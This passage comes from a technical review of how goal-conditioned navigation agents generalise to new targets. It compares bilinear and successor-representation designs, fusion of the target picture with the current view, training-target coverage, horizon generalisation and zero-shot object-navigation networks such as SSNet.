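The paper describes f as "what happens next" and φ as "where to go next". In the corridor, each can be a single number: f is +1 for a step to the right and −1 for a step to the left, and φ is g − s. But φ now takes s and g together, so it could just as well learn the switch rule, with an output of +1 for target 5 and −1 for everything else. The new design makes the approach rule easy to express, but it doesn't ensure that the agent learns it.

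### What the bilinear tests measured

Hong and colleagues tested new goals with a simulated robot arm that pushes, slides or lifts an object to a given position. In the left-to-right test, they trained on goals in the left half of the workspace and then continued training on goals in the right half. In the near-to-far test, they trained on goals within a fixed distance of the centre and then on goals further out. The bilinear network adapted faster than a joint network on all tasks in both tests. When they froze f and retrained only φ, the bilinear network still beat the joint network but levelled off below the version with both parts retrained. So f had learned something that applied to the new goals, but its role was not fully separate from that of φ.

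This is a fairly clean test of architecture, because the networks had about the same number of weights and used the same learning algorithm. Other ways of dividing the inputs, such as f(s, a, g) · φ(g), learned more slowly, so the benefit depends on how the inputs are split between the two lists being multiplied. However, the bilinear network may have had a head start in the lifting task, where it succeeded in 59% of episodes before the switch to right-hand goals, compared with 50% for the joint network. In the sliding task, it started far behind, at 48% compared with 81%, and still adapted better.

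The tests measure how quickly an agent learns new goals with further training, so they are weaker evidence about a navigator that must find a new target straight away. Hong and colleagues also split only the value function. The policy that picked the actions was an ordinary network with s and g joined as input, and the design does not prevent such a network from learning a switch.

*Unified Policy Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation* (2026) deals with this second limitation. It splits the policy as well, into modules that depend on the state and weights that depend on the goal. After training on some directions of movement, the agent could also move in directions between them without further training. This is interpolation, like reaching cell 3 after training on cells on both sides of it.

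*Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) addresses goals outside the trained range for robots that learn by imitation from camera images. Its method retrieves a suitable training example and predicts the action from that example and its difference from the new case. In the corridor, this would mean treating target 3 as "target 1, plus two cells". The method needs a representation in which such differences are meaningful, and finding one for camera images is a large part of the problem it tries to solve.

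The simpler split has not performed well on harder tasks. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) compares a directly learned ψ(s, a) · φ(g) with a method that splits only state and goal, then works out which direction of change in the state leads towards the goal. With equal training budgets, the directly learned version performed worse on all nine tasks, by 0.07 to 0.41.

### Successor representations

Another way to reuse knowledge is to separate where the agent will go from what it is looking for. Ma, Wen and Bengio (2018), in *Universal Successor Representations for Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, considered tasks in which the environment works the same way throughout and only the goal changes. The method describes each state by a list of features x(s) and each target by a list of weights w(g), chosen so that x(s′) · w(g) is approximately the reward for arriving in s′. The value of a state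 is then

$$V(s, g) = \psi(s, g) \cdot w(g)$$

where ψ, the *successor representation*, is the sum of the features that the agent expects to meet on its way, with later ones counting for less.

In the corridor, let x(s) have a 1 for the occupied cell and a 0 for every other cell. From cell 2, the route to target 5 passes through cells 3, 4 and 5. If each further step reduces the weight by a tenth, the route's successor representation is (0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81). The route to target 1 gives (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). For target 3, w is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), so the route to target 5 has a value of 1 and the route to target 1 has a value of 0. An agent that compares its old routes in this way would go right, even though it never trained on target 3. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019) built on this kind of reuse in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, and distinguished it from generalisation that depends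 on a network interpolating between task descriptions.

Successor representation methods for target-driven navigation depend largely on interpolation, because networks must produce both ψ and w from a picture of the new target. Siriwardhana, Weerasekera and Nanayakkara (2018), in *Target Driven Visual Navigation with Hybrid Asynchronous Universal Successor Representations*, trained an agent on five targets in one simulated bathroom and tested it on 50. The agent reached many of the new targets, but they did not compare it with any other network, so the result does not show that successor representations were the reason.

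*VUSFA* (Siriwardhana, Weerasakera and colleagues, 2019) compared four networks trained on 20 targets in four rooms. Each network then had to reach all 1,732 possible views in those rooms, from ten random starting points per view. An episode succeeded if the agent arrived within 500 steps. The paper's implementation of Zhu and colleagues' network succeeded in 15.0% of episodes. Splitting its value function into ψ and w raised this to 16.2%, and also giving ψ to the policy as an extra input raised it to 17.2%. Adding a limit on how much information about the picture the embedding could carry, to discourage memorising the trained targets, raised it to 20.0%.

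Each network adds one part to the one before, so the comparison separates the contribution of each part. Successor representations account for about 2 of the 5 points, and the limit on information accounts for nearly 3. Differences of a point or two may be due to chance, because there is only one figure per network and the spread between training runs isn't reported. In the living room, the split value function did slightly worse than the baseline (16.7% against 17.2%).

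The larger worry is that all four figures are low. Siriwardhana and colleagues report no random-walk baseline, but the random walker that Zhu and colleagues ran in the same simulator needed 2,744 steps on average to reach a target. If its chance of arriving is about the same at every step, it would arrive within 500 steps in roughly 17% of episodes. The rooms and targets were different, so the comparison is rough, but none of the four networks is clearly better than random movement at finding new targets.

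### Generating the next view first

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Visual Navigation with Information-Theoretic Regularization*, changed the route by which the target influences the action. Their training objective includes a term for the *mutual information* between the action a and the next view x′, given the current view x:

$$I(a; x' \mid x) = H(a \mid x) - H(a \mid x, x')$$

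H measures uncertainty. The quantity is large when the action is hard to guess from the current view alone but obvious from the current and next views together. For example, if a doorway has moved from the left of the picture to the middle, the agent must have turned left.

The network works in two stages. It first uses the current view and the target picture to generate features of the view that the agent should see next. It then predicts the action from the current view, the generated view and the previous action. The second stage does not use the target picture directly, so what the agent learns there applies to every target. The first stage still depends on the target. In the corridor, an agent in cell 2 with target 3 should generate the view from cell 3. If it generates the view from cell 1 instead, it will competently walk left, away from the target.

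Wu and colleagues tested several agents in 20 new simulated rooms, with 1,000 episodes for known types of target object and 1,000 for new types. The agents had to stop without being told to. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Agent | Known targets | New targets | Gap | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of Zhu and colleagues, trained on rewards | 20.0 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 50% |
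| The same, trained to copy shortest paths | 23.0 | 12.3 | 10.7 | 47% |
| Network with memory, copying shortest paths | 29.1 | 30.0 | −0.9 | none |
| Full two-stage model | 45.7 | 37.7 | 8.0 | 18% |
| Two-stage model without randomness in the generated view | 41.2 | 35.7 | 5.5 | 13% |

The second row is the better control for the full two-stage model, because that agent had the same inputs, the same image-processing layers and access to the same shortest paths. Comparison with the top row would be unfair, because the full model learned from shortest paths and saw in four directions at once, while the network of Zhu and colleagues lacked its room-specific layers. The full model beat the second-row agent by 25.4 points on new targets and by 22.7 on known ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from better navigation in general, and only a small part was specific to new targets.

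The network with memory mapped pictures directly to actions, and its performance did not drop on new targets. This makes it even harder to credit the generated view with narrowing the gap between trained and new targets. The new objects may have been slightly easier to find (a random walker succeeded in 2.0% of those episodes and 1.2% of the others), but that cannot explain the difference between this network and the one in the row above it.

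In a follow-up, *Towards Target-Driven Visual Navigation in Indoor Scenes via Generative Imitation Learning*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2020), much of the same team, ran a more direct test. They removed the generating stage and left the rest of the system unchanged. Success on new targets in new homes fell from 28.7% to 22.6%. In the team's earlier experiments on the same collection of homes, success rates typically varied by about 2 percentage points between training runs, so the drop is probably real. They did not report the same comparison for trained targets, and the generating stage may have helped with those just as much.

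The follow-up also tested agents in kitchens they knew from training. The two-stage model succeeded in 91.6% of episodes with trained targets and 86.3% with new ones. A rival system, which combined reinforcement learning with a graph of spatial relations between objects, fell from 98.4% to 44.3%. The switch rule would produce a large drop like this, but the two systems differ in so many ways, including how they learned, that it is unclear which difference was responsible.

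### Comparing the two pictures early

In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025), Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf trained a series of agents with the same memory, rewards and number of steps, varying only the part that combines the target picture with the current view. In *late fusion*, each picture passes through its own network, and only the finished embeddings are combined, much as in the design of Zhu and colleagues. *Channel stacking* joins the channels of the two pictures and feeds them to one network as a single image. *Cross-attention* lets the network match each small patch of one picture with patches of the other.

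The table shows the percentage of successful runs in 14 new buildings. Some simulators let an agent slide along a wall after hitting it, which real robots cannot do, so Monaci and colleagues tested with and without sliding.

| How the pictures meet | Sliding allowed | No sliding |
|---|---|---|
| Late fusion (three versions) | 12.5–13.8 | 6.9–13.2 |
| Channel stacking (three versions) | 71.1–83.6 | 31.7–44.6 |
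| Cross-attention, not pretrained | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cross-attention, pretrained | 90.5 | 81.7 |

Late fusion did badly in both settings, probably because each picture is condensed before the network can check which parts of it match the other. *Early Fusion for Goal Directed Robotic Vision* (2018) had already compared late concatenation with designs that bring the request in sooner, for requested objects. Channel stacking's strong results depended on sliding. *FGPrompt* (2023), which uses channel stacking, had reached 92% success without pretraining, but Monaci and colleagues attribute most of that success to the simulator's sliding setting.

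The network with cross-attention had also been pretrained to estimate the position of one camera relative to the other, so its advantage reflects both the architecture and the pretraining. Monaci and colleagues partly separated these effects by removing the cross-attention layers from the pretrained network and training a small additional network to estimate the relative position from the two separate embeddings. Its estimates were within 2 metres and 20 degrees in 38.6% of cases, against 96.8% with cross-attention in place. Pretrained features alone were therefore not enough when the two images were combined only after being encoded separately.

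All the test buildings and target pictures were new, so the experiment doesn't measure the gap between seen and unseen targets, but its results suggest why an agent might have one. The late-fusion network of Zhu and colleagues learned to reach its trained targets in rooms it knew, where telling the targets apart is enough. In a new building, the agent has to work out from the pictures themselves where the target lies, and telling targets apart doesn't help with that. The late-fusion agents in this experiment nearly always failed. The two studies differ in their rooms, training and stopping rules, but together their results fit the idea that late fusion makes the switch rule easy to learn and the approach rule hard.

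## How many targets are trained and how far away the new ones lie

Training on target 3 as well as targets 1 and 5 would have ruled out the switch rule in the corridor, whatever the network's design. Agents may therefore fail on new targets because they trained on too few targets, or because the new ones lie too far from any used in training. Zhu and colleagues tested both possibilities with their own network.

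### One, two, four or eight training targets

They trained versions of the network on 1, 2, 4 or 8 targets in ten of their largest simulated rooms. They then tested on ten new targets that were 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps from the nearest trained target, with 100 episodes for each new target. A step forward covers half a metre, so even the most distant new targets were within 4 metres of a trained one. An episode counted as a success if the agent reached the target within 500 steps.

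Success on new targets rose with the number of trained targets. For any given number of trained targets, success was higher on new targets that were closer to a trained one.

Every version trained for 20 million frames, so the agents with eight targets practised each one about an eighth as much as the agents with one target did. Training on more targets still helped. More targets don't always help when the amount of training is fixed. In a crafting game, *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) found that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned relatively less well as its set of goals grew, because it learned about only one goal from each step of experience. Zheng and colleagues' results for object categories agree with those from Zhu and colleagues' rooms. Adding training targets raised success on objects absent from training, though it slightly lowered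 success on known ones.

An agent trained on only one target in a room can ignore the target picture, because it should always go to the same place. With two targets, it needs the picture, but it can still succeed by using it to choose between two memorised routes. With eight targets, the network has more routes to memorise, so it becomes more advantageous to learn a rule that relates the target to the agent's position.

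Zhu and colleagues attribute the effect of nearness to the agent's better understanding of the regions around its trained targets. But some successes on nearby targets may have been accidental. An agent on its way to a trained target is likely to pass close to that target's neighbours, and the environment ended the episode as soon as the agent reached the right spot and faced the right way.

### Quick arrival or complete failure

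Zhu and colleagues reported success rates here instead of average path lengths because the agents either reached a new target quickly or did not reach it at all.

The agent was probably moving with some purpose, because it regularly arrived early. A random walker will sometimes arrive within 500 steps too, but its arrivals will be spread fairly evenly over those steps.

That purpose need not have been to reach the new target. The switch rule produces the same pattern in the corridor, where the agent reaches target 3 quickly if it lies on the way to cell 1 and otherwise never reaches it. The failures are just as ambiguous. The agent may have turned back and forth in a corner, which would be a capability failure, or it may have walked competently to a trained target and stayed there, which would look like goal misgeneralisation. Both score zero. A record of where the failed episodes ended would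 help to separate them, but Zhu and colleagues give only success rates. (Even that record would need care. In training, the episode always ended at the trained target, so the agent never learned what to do after arriving there.)

Narrow training coverage can produce either failure. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) argues that incomplete coverage can lead an agent to learn a proxy goal, because situations where the proxy and the true goal require different actions are then too rare to affect training.

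### The same five targets in rooms of different sizes

Siriwardhana and colleagues trained their agents on five targets in each of four rooms. The rooms differ in size, so the five targets were a larger share of the possible views in the smaller rooms. The table shows success rates in percent over all views for their version of Zhu and colleagues' network and for their own full network.

| Room | Share of views trained | Zhu and colleagues' network | Full network |
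|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom | 2.8% | 14.2 | 27.9 |
| Bedroom | 1.2% | 17.8 | 23.0 |
| Living room | 1.1% | 17.2 | 18.5 |
| Kitchen | 0.7% | 10.9 | 17.1 |

The full network's success rate follows coverage exactly. However, a small room is also easier to search by wandering, and four rooms are too few to separate the effect of coverage from that of room size. The older network does not fit the pattern, because its success rate is lower in the bathroom than in the bedroom or living room. Both networks trained on the same five bathroom targets, but their success rates there differ by almost 14 points, which coverage cannot explain.

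### A bound on the loss from new targets

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, give a mathematical account of coverage for *offline* learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. They compare the learned policy π with an expert policy π_E that reaches every target well. The agent copies a stand-in for this expert, written π̂_E, which they build from the recordings by giving better actions more weight. S is the distribution of pairs of start and target in training, and T is the distribution in the test. With probability at least 1 − δ,

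$$\text{loss on } T \;\le\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[\hat{\varepsilon}_S(\hat{\pi}_E, \pi) + \varepsilon_S(\hat{\pi}_E, \pi_E) + d_1(T, S) + \sqrt{\frac{\log 2|\Pi| + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}\,\right]$$

The loss is the average reward that the agent misses, compared with the expert, on the test pairs. R_max is the largest reward for a single step, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much less later rewards count. The four terms in the bracket are:

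- the *imitation error*, which measures how far the agent's actions differ from those of the stand-in on the training data;
- the *expert gap*, which measures how far the stand-in itself differs from the true expert;
- the *distribution shift* d₁, which measures how far the test pairs differ from the training pairs;
- a *sampling term*, which shrinks as the number of samples m grows and increases with |Π|, the number of policies the agent could have learned.

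Only the distribution shift depends on the test targets. This shift, d₁, is twice the largest difference between test and training in the probability of any set of pairs. Suppose the corridor agent trains on targets 1 and 5 and the test uses only target 3. The set of all pairs with target 3 then has probability 1 in the test and 0 in training, so d₁ is 2, its maximum. If half of the test episodes use target 3 and the other half match the training episodes, d₁ is 1.

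The bound is little help in predicting how large the drop will be. Yang and colleagues set γ to 0.98 in their experiments, which makes the factor in front of the bracket 5,000 times R_max. But no agent can collect more than 50 times R_max in total, so as soon as d₁ exceeds 0.01, the bound allows complete failure. The bound also counts a target as equally new whether it is one step from a trained one or at the other end of the building, so it can't explain why the agents of Zhu and colleagues did better on nearby targets.

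A second theorem in the same work concerns an agent whose test targets nobody knows in advance. The worst possible shift is then smallest if all pairs of start and target carry equal weight in training. Their method, GOAT, approximates this by training five value networks and giving more weight to samples on which the five disagree, since they tend to disagree where data is scarce. In simulated tasks with a robot arm or hand, this added 4.5 points to the success rate on unseen targets. Giving more weight to recorded actions that turned out well added 24.3. The quality of the copied actions therefore mattered more than even coverage, at least for these recordings. (Reweighting also can't supply a target that is missing altogether, because any multiple of zero is zero.)

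### Training on half a circle

A simpler example from the same work shows how much the learning method can matter when coverage stays the same. An agent moves around a plane, with its position and target each given as a pair of coordinates. The training recordings lie mainly in the upper half of a circle of radius 10. The test targets lie all the way round that circle and round a larger one of radius 20. The best policy is to move straight towards the target, as in the approach rule.

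One of the methods is *pessimistic*. An offline agent may overestimate the value of actions missing from the recordings, and it cannot correct the error by trying them. Pessimistic methods therefore lower the estimated value of such actions. This is sensible near the recorded routes, but a target in the lower half requires moves that are rare in the recordings, and the agent has learned to assign them low values. When trained on clean expert recordings, the pessimistic agent stayed in the upper half.

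Plain behaviour cloning has no such constraint. In clean recordings the action always points from the agent to the target, and a network that has learned this relation can also apply it to targets in the lower half. The table gives success rates in percent for targets on the smaller and the larger circle.

| Recordings | Behaviour cloning | Pessimistic method | GOAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clean | 67 / 45 | 39 / 1 | 86 / 48 |
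| 10 noisy | 29 / 6 | 52 / 16 | 94 / 69 |
| 50 noisy | 57 / 10 | 84 / 75 | 100 / 92 |

Noise reverses the ranking of the first two methods, because behaviour cloning copies the bad actions as well as the good ones. With 50 noisy recordings instead of 10, the pessimistic method's success on the larger circle rose from 16% to 75%, so more data can recover much of the performance lost to pessimism.

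The robot tasks resemble the noisy case. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 59.5% of episodes with targets from the trained region and 21.7% with targets that required going outside it. The pessimistic method fell from 68.7% to 46.5%, and the best version of GOAT from 91.2% to 70.9%. All three learned from the same recordings, but their success rates fell by 64%, 32% and 22% in relative terms. Network design also matters. In *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents trained on targets in one quarter of the workspace did worse when tested on all of it, but a network with built-in rotational symmetry handled the wider range better than an ordinary one.

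Behaviour cloning probably succeeds on the circle largely because the network receives coordinates. It can apply the rule "move by the difference between target and position" in new regions because subtraction works the same way everywhere. An agent that receives two photographs first has to work out their relative position.

### From nearby targets to distant ones

An agent may have practised reaching every target, but only from nearby. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) examine when such an agent can also reach targets from farther away, an ability they call *horizon generalisation*.

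Their answer rests on a distance d(s, g) that reflects how long the agent needs to get from s to g. The distance can differ between directions, as it would with a door that opens only one way, but it must satisfy the triangle inequality

$$d(s, g) \le d(s, w) + d(w, g)$$

for every waypoint w: passing through w can never make the journey shorter. A distance of this kind is a *quasimetric*. When w lies on a shortest route, the two sides are equal.

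A policy is *planning invariant* if it chooses the same action for the final target as for such a waypoint, so that π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w). A planning-invariant robot in the bedroom would take the same first step whether its target was the kitchen or the hallway in between. Adding a route planner would not help this robot, because it already behaves as if it had one.

The theorem says that if an agent always takes the action with the shortest remaining distance according to a quasimetric, and acts optimally whenever start and target are less than c apart, then it acts optimally at any distance. The proof starts with a target up to 2c away, for which a shortest route has a waypoint within c of the agent. The agent already acts optimally for the waypoint, and planning invariance means that it takes the same action for the target. Repeating the argument extends the range to 4c, 8c and so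 on until it covers all the states.

Suppose the agent in the corridor has learned to step from every cell to its neighbours. When it is in cell 1 and its target is cell 5, it steps right, as it would if its target were cell 2. In cell 2 it acts as if its target were cell 3, and it continues this way until it reaches cell 5. But this agent trained with all five cells as targets. The agent that trained only on targets 1 and 5 does not meet the theorem's condition, because it never learned to reach cell 3 from a neighbouring cell. Myers and colleagues explicitly exclude states that the agent has never encountered, and in their setting only the combination of start and target is new.

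New combinations are still a serious problem. *AnyGoal* (2026) calls covering every pair unrealistic in many control problems, and *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) notes that the usual way of drawing extra targets from a recording misses pairs that never occur in the same recording.

Optimal performance on nearby targets does not guarantee horizon generalisation. An agent could act optimally for every target up to 10 steps away but set off in the wrong direction for one target 11 steps away. Training only on the nearby targets can't rule out such an agent. Planning invariance does not guarantee horizon generalisation either. An agent that moves at random is perfectly planning invariant, because neither the target nor the waypoint affects its actions, but it is poor at reaching even nearby targets.

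### How far the skill carries in practice

Real agents make some errors each time the distance doubles. Myers and colleagues describe this with a factor η, the share of its success rate that an agent keeps at each doubling. An agent that always succeeds at 5 metres would succeed in about 51% of episodes at 40 metres if η = 0.8, and in 12.5% if η = 0.5.

Their first experiment used a maze and 3,000 recordings of random movement, each 50 steps long. Only 14% of possible start-target pairs occurred together in any recording. One agent chose its moves using distances averaged directly from the recordings. A second agent used corrected distances. Wherever a route through some waypoint was shorter than the recorded distance, they used the shorter value instead, and they repeated this until nothing changed. The corrected distances gave almost perfect horizon generalisation, which is not very surprising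 because the procedure closely resembles a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths.

Neural networks did less well. A network whose architecture enforces the triangle inequality reached an η of about 0.8, while networks that used straight-line distance between embeddings reached about 0.5. Methods that benefited less from an added planner also generalised better to long distances, as the theory predicts. In a harder test, a simulated four-legged robot trained on targets at most 10 metres from the start and then had to reach more distant ones. Both the learning algorithm and the network design affected how much its success dropped at longer distances, and it dropped with every method.

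Later results are mixed. In *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025) used a quasimetric for simulated tasks of up to 4,000 steps and for joining parts of different recordings on a real robot arm. But in a box-moving test in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025), a quasimetric method had a lower success rate and a wider gap between training and test than a method without one. A larger value network narrowed the gap considerably for both types of learning algorithm in that study. The triangle inequality seems to help with walking through mazes, but it's less clear that it helps when an agent must combine several subtasks.

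### When distant training targets do harm

Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) found in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* that training agents on targets at every distance can backfire. They studied agents that learn from recordings by *relabelling*, in which the training procedure picks a later state from a recording and treats it as the target the agent had been heading for.

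If the chosen state comes one step later, it practically determines the action. If it comes a hundred steps later, many first actions could have led there. A robot that turns left by mistake and then corrects itself ends up in the same kitchen as one that turned right at once. Zhou and colleagues measure how much information the target G gives about the action A once the state S is known, using the mutual information I(A; G | S). They prove that it can never increase as the target moves further into the future. A network that trains mostly on distant targets may therefore learn to make little use of the target.

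To test this, they used a planner with perfect knowledge to give each agent a series of waypoints at a fixed, short distance, so the test was equally hard for all agents, whatever distances they had trained on. Behaviour cloning agents became much worse at reaching these waypoints as their training targets became more distant. Reinforcement learning agents suffered less. In both groups, changes in the target had relatively less influence on the action, even for nearby targets. Some agents that trained on a mixture of distances still did well, so the range of distances alone does not determine how well an agent does.

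The proposed remedy first trains a second agent only on nearby targets. The main agent then learns to match how strongly the second agent's actions respond to changes in the state. In a task with three cubes, this raised success from 4% to 30% without any new recordings.

### Which drops coverage explains

Low coverage in training is a good explanation for much of the drop on places not seen in training within a familiar room. Siriwardhana and colleagues trained their agents on little more than 1% of the views, and many rules that fit those few targets must fail elsewhere. Low coverage also explains why an agent trained on a target can still fail to reach it from a distant start.

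The choice of training targets can't explain why agents trained on the same targets differed so much in the bathroom and on the half circle. The bilinear value networks of Hong and colleagues also adapted faster than ordinary ones after training on the same goals. The training targets determine which rules fit the data, and the network and learning algorithm determine which of those rules the agent adopts.

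Distance in metres is also the wrong measure for new object categories, because a toaster may stand right beside a kettle that the agent has found hundreds of times. Distance in meaning fits the results better, since DAgRL's performance dropped only about half as much on near-synonyms of its trained targets as on unrelated targets. Yet Liu and colleagues' agent had almost no gap between trained and new targets once it no longer had to recognise objects. More training categories could therefore do little to improve how that agent moves through a building, and would have to help mainly by teaching it to recognise more objects.

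## Networks that compare objects with the target instead of learning object classes

Researchers can prepare an agent for new categories by training it on more categories or by changing its inputs so that those for a new category closely resemble those for an old one. Several teams have tried the second approach since 2022, mostly in the same simulated rooms and with the same 22 targets.

### Inputs that identify the class

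The crudest way to give a network its target is a *one-hot* code, a list with one position per class, with a 1 for the target and 0 for the rest. If an agent trained on 18 classes that didn't include toasters, its code has no position for a toaster. *Multiple Thinking Achieving Meta-Ability Decoupling for Object Navigation* (2023) gives this as one reason its main model can't search for new objects. Word embeddings remove this limit because "toaster" has an embedding too. But a network can still treat the embedding of "mug" as an arbitrary code and learn a separate behaviour for it, as in the switch rule.

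Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued in *Zero-Shot Object Goal Visual Navigation* that agents fail on new classes largely because they overfit to the trained ones, and that the usual inputs encourage this. Image features encode what particular objects look like, and graphs of object relations have a node for each class. Their agent, which later papers call SSNet, does not take image features or relation graphs as input.

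SSNet was compared with MJOLNIR, an agent that *Learning hierarchical relationships for object-goal navigation* (Qiu, Pal and Christensen, 2020) introduced to find small objects with the help of larger ones nearby, such as a toaster near a stove. MJOLNIR receives five numbers for each of 101 object classes, one of which measures how similar the class is to the target, and a graph containing the word embedding of every class. SSNet keeps the five numbers but drops the graph, so both agents receive each class's similarity to the target and differ mainly in how much other class information they receive.

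### How SSNet chooses an action

At each step, SSNet turns the camera picture into an action as follows.

1. A detector lists the objects in view. Each class on a fixed list gets a row [v, x, y, area], where v is 1 if an object of that class is visible and 0 if not, x and y are the centre of the box around it, and area is the size of the box.
2. A fifth number is added to each row: the cosine similarity between the word embedding of that class and that of the target.
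3. A *self-attention* layer mixes the rows. For each class it computes a weighted combination of all rows, with weights that depend on the rows' contents, so the network can take account of a stove when it processes the row for a microwave.
4. An *LSTM*, a network with a memory that it updates at every step, combines the result with information from earlier steps.
5. The last layers give a probability for each of six actions: move forward 0.25 metres, turn left or right by 45 degrees, tilt the camera up or down by 30 degrees, or stop.

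Step 2 uses the same cosine measure with which Yokoyama and colleagues sorted their categories. Real word embeddings here have 300 numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the target is a toaster with the embedding (3, 4, 0), and the list includes a coffee machine with (4, 3, 0) and a sofa with (0, 3, 4). All three have length 5, so

$$\cos(\text{coffee machine, toaster}) = \frac{4 \cdot 3 + 3 \cdot 4 + 0 \cdot 0}{5 \cdot 5} = 0.96, \qquad \cos(\text{sofa, toaster}) = \frac{0 \cdot 3 + 3 \cdot 4 + 4 \cdot 0}{5 \cdot 5} = 0.48$$

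If the coffee machine is visible on the left of the picture, its row might be [1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.04, 0.96]. A useful rule would be to approach visible objects with a high fifth number, which the agent could do without knowing what a toaster is.

The reward encourages the same behaviour. The agent receives a reward of 5 for stopping with the target in view. Before that, whenever it sees an object more similar to the target than any it has seen so far in the episode, it receives a reward equal to that object's similarity to the target. For every other step, it receives −0.01.

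Zhao and colleagues call these inputs "class-unrelated", which overstates the case. The rows always come in the same order, so the network can learn which row belongs to the coffee machine. The embeddings never change either, so each target produces its own fixed column of similarities, which the network could use to identify the target. Li, Zhang and Lu (2023) pursued a similar idea in *Zero-Shot Object Goal Visual Navigation With Class-Independent Relationship Network* and also tested it across targets and scenes.

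### Both scores rise and the gap stays

Zhao and colleagues trained agents in 80 AI2-THOR rooms and tested them in 40 new ones. They divided the 22 target classes into seen and unseen sets in two ways. In the 18/4 split, the unseen targets are the toaster, laptop, pillow and toilet paper, one for each type of room. The 14/8 split adds the apple, television, alarm clock and mirror to the unseen targets. An episode succeeds if the agent stops with the target in view and within 1.5 metres. The table gives success rates in percent. The simple baseline joins image features and the target's word embedding, much like the network of Zhu and colleagues.

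| Agent | 18/4, trained | 18/4, unseen | Gap | 14/8, trained | 14/8, unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 9.5 | 10.8 | −1.3 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 0.7 |
| Simple baseline | 17.7 | 16.9 | 0.8 | 30.4 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| MJOLNIR | 51.9 | 20.7 | 31.2 | 52.7 | 12.3 | 40.4 |
| SSNet | 59.0 | 28.6 | 30.4 | 59.3 | 21.5 | 37.8 |

SSNet outperformed MJOLNIR by 7 to 9 points on both trained and unseen targets, so the gap between the two groups of targets hardly changed. If class information in the input were the main cause of that gap, removing much of it should have helped more with unseen targets than with trained ones. There is some sign of this in the relative drops on the 18/4 split, where the success rate on unseen targets was 60% lower than on trained ones for MJOLNIR and 52% lower for SSNet.

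When the shortest path was at least five steps, SSNet found unseen targets more often than MJOLNIR, but the size of its lead depended on the split. On the 18/4 split, SSNet found the target in 12.5% of episodes and MJOLNIR in 10.6%. On the 14/8 split, the rates were 13.0% and 6.0%.

MJOLNIR may also have had too little training. Zhao and colleagues trained every agent for 900,000 episodes, whereas Qiu and colleagues had used 3 million. With all 22 classes as training targets, MJOLNIR scored 58.9% and SSNet 63.7% after the shorter training, but Qiu and colleagues had reported 65.3% for MJOLNIR after the longer training. The shorter training could therefore explain part of SSNet's lead on trained targets.

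(The printed list of the 18 trained classes includes the laptop and toilet paper, which are also on the unseen list, and omits the television and mirror. This is probably a misprint, since a later study with nearly the same split lists the television and mirror as trained.)

Zhao and colleagues offer further evidence of overfitting. The baselines' success rates peaked early in training and then declined, while SSNet's kept improving. The plot's caption gives the class splits but not whether the curves cover trained targets, unseen targets or both. A decline on unseen targets alone would suggest that the baselines were specialising in their trained classes. A decline on trained targets would suggest overfitting to the training rooms instead, because all the test rooms were new. Overfitting to rooms does happen in this simulator. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, the scene-prior method of Yang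 and colleagues succeeded in about 90% of episodes in training rooms and 35% in new ones.

### The missing row

SSNet's fixed list contains the trained classes and other objects that are never targets, but it has no rows for the unseen classes. If an agent is looking for a toaster, its input has no value for the toaster even when one is in the middle of its picture and perfectly detected. The agent can only go to where related objects are and guess when to stop.

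The lack of a row for an unseen target also makes the input unfamiliar. During training, the target always had a row, and its similarity was exactly 1. A network could learn to find the row with a 1, steer towards the box in that row, and stop when the box is large enough. It can't apply this rule to an unseen target, because no row contains a 1. SSNet's 30-point gap may therefore come less from overfitting than from the target being missing from its input.

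In *AION*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) provide a test of this explanation, although they had a different purpose. They retrained MJOLNIR, SSNet and two other agents for a drone in AI2-THOR, giving each the position and size of the box around the target as an extra input. On the 18/4 split, SSNet succeeded in 72.3% of episodes with trained targets and 77.8% with unseen ones. MJOLNIR, which kept its graph, scored 81.2% and 90.7%. Even the simple baseline scored 76.7% and 81.5%. On the 14/8 split, MJOLNIR and SSNet were about equal, and both again did slightly better on unseen targets.

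Once the input showed where the target was, the gap closed for agents with and without class information. Success rates from a drone aren't comparable with those from a robot on the floor, and the unseen objects may be easier to spot from the air. The box may also have made the other inputs unimportant, in which case class information could still do harm without the box. But the results give little support to the idea that MJOLNIR failed on new targets because of its graph.

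Yan and colleagues' own drone also receives a direct comparison between picture and target. A pretrained vision-language model, CLIP, rates how well each patch of the camera picture matches the target's name. Removing the box but keeping these ratings reduced success from 88.7% to 14.0% on trained targets and from 95.0% to 16.2% on unseen ones. Removing the ratings but keeping the box reduced success by about 7 points on both, so the patch comparison helped a little, and no more with unseen targets than with trained ones.

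### Subtracting the target

Lian and Zhang (2024) designed TDANet partly to overcome SSNet's fixed list. It accepts any number of detected objects, including those of new classes. Each object enters as 303 numbers: the x and y position of its box, the area of the box, and the 300 numbers of its word embedding. The target enters in the same format, with a position of (0.5, 0.5) and an area of 0.25. These values describe the view the agent should have at the end, with the target centred and filling a quarter of the picture.

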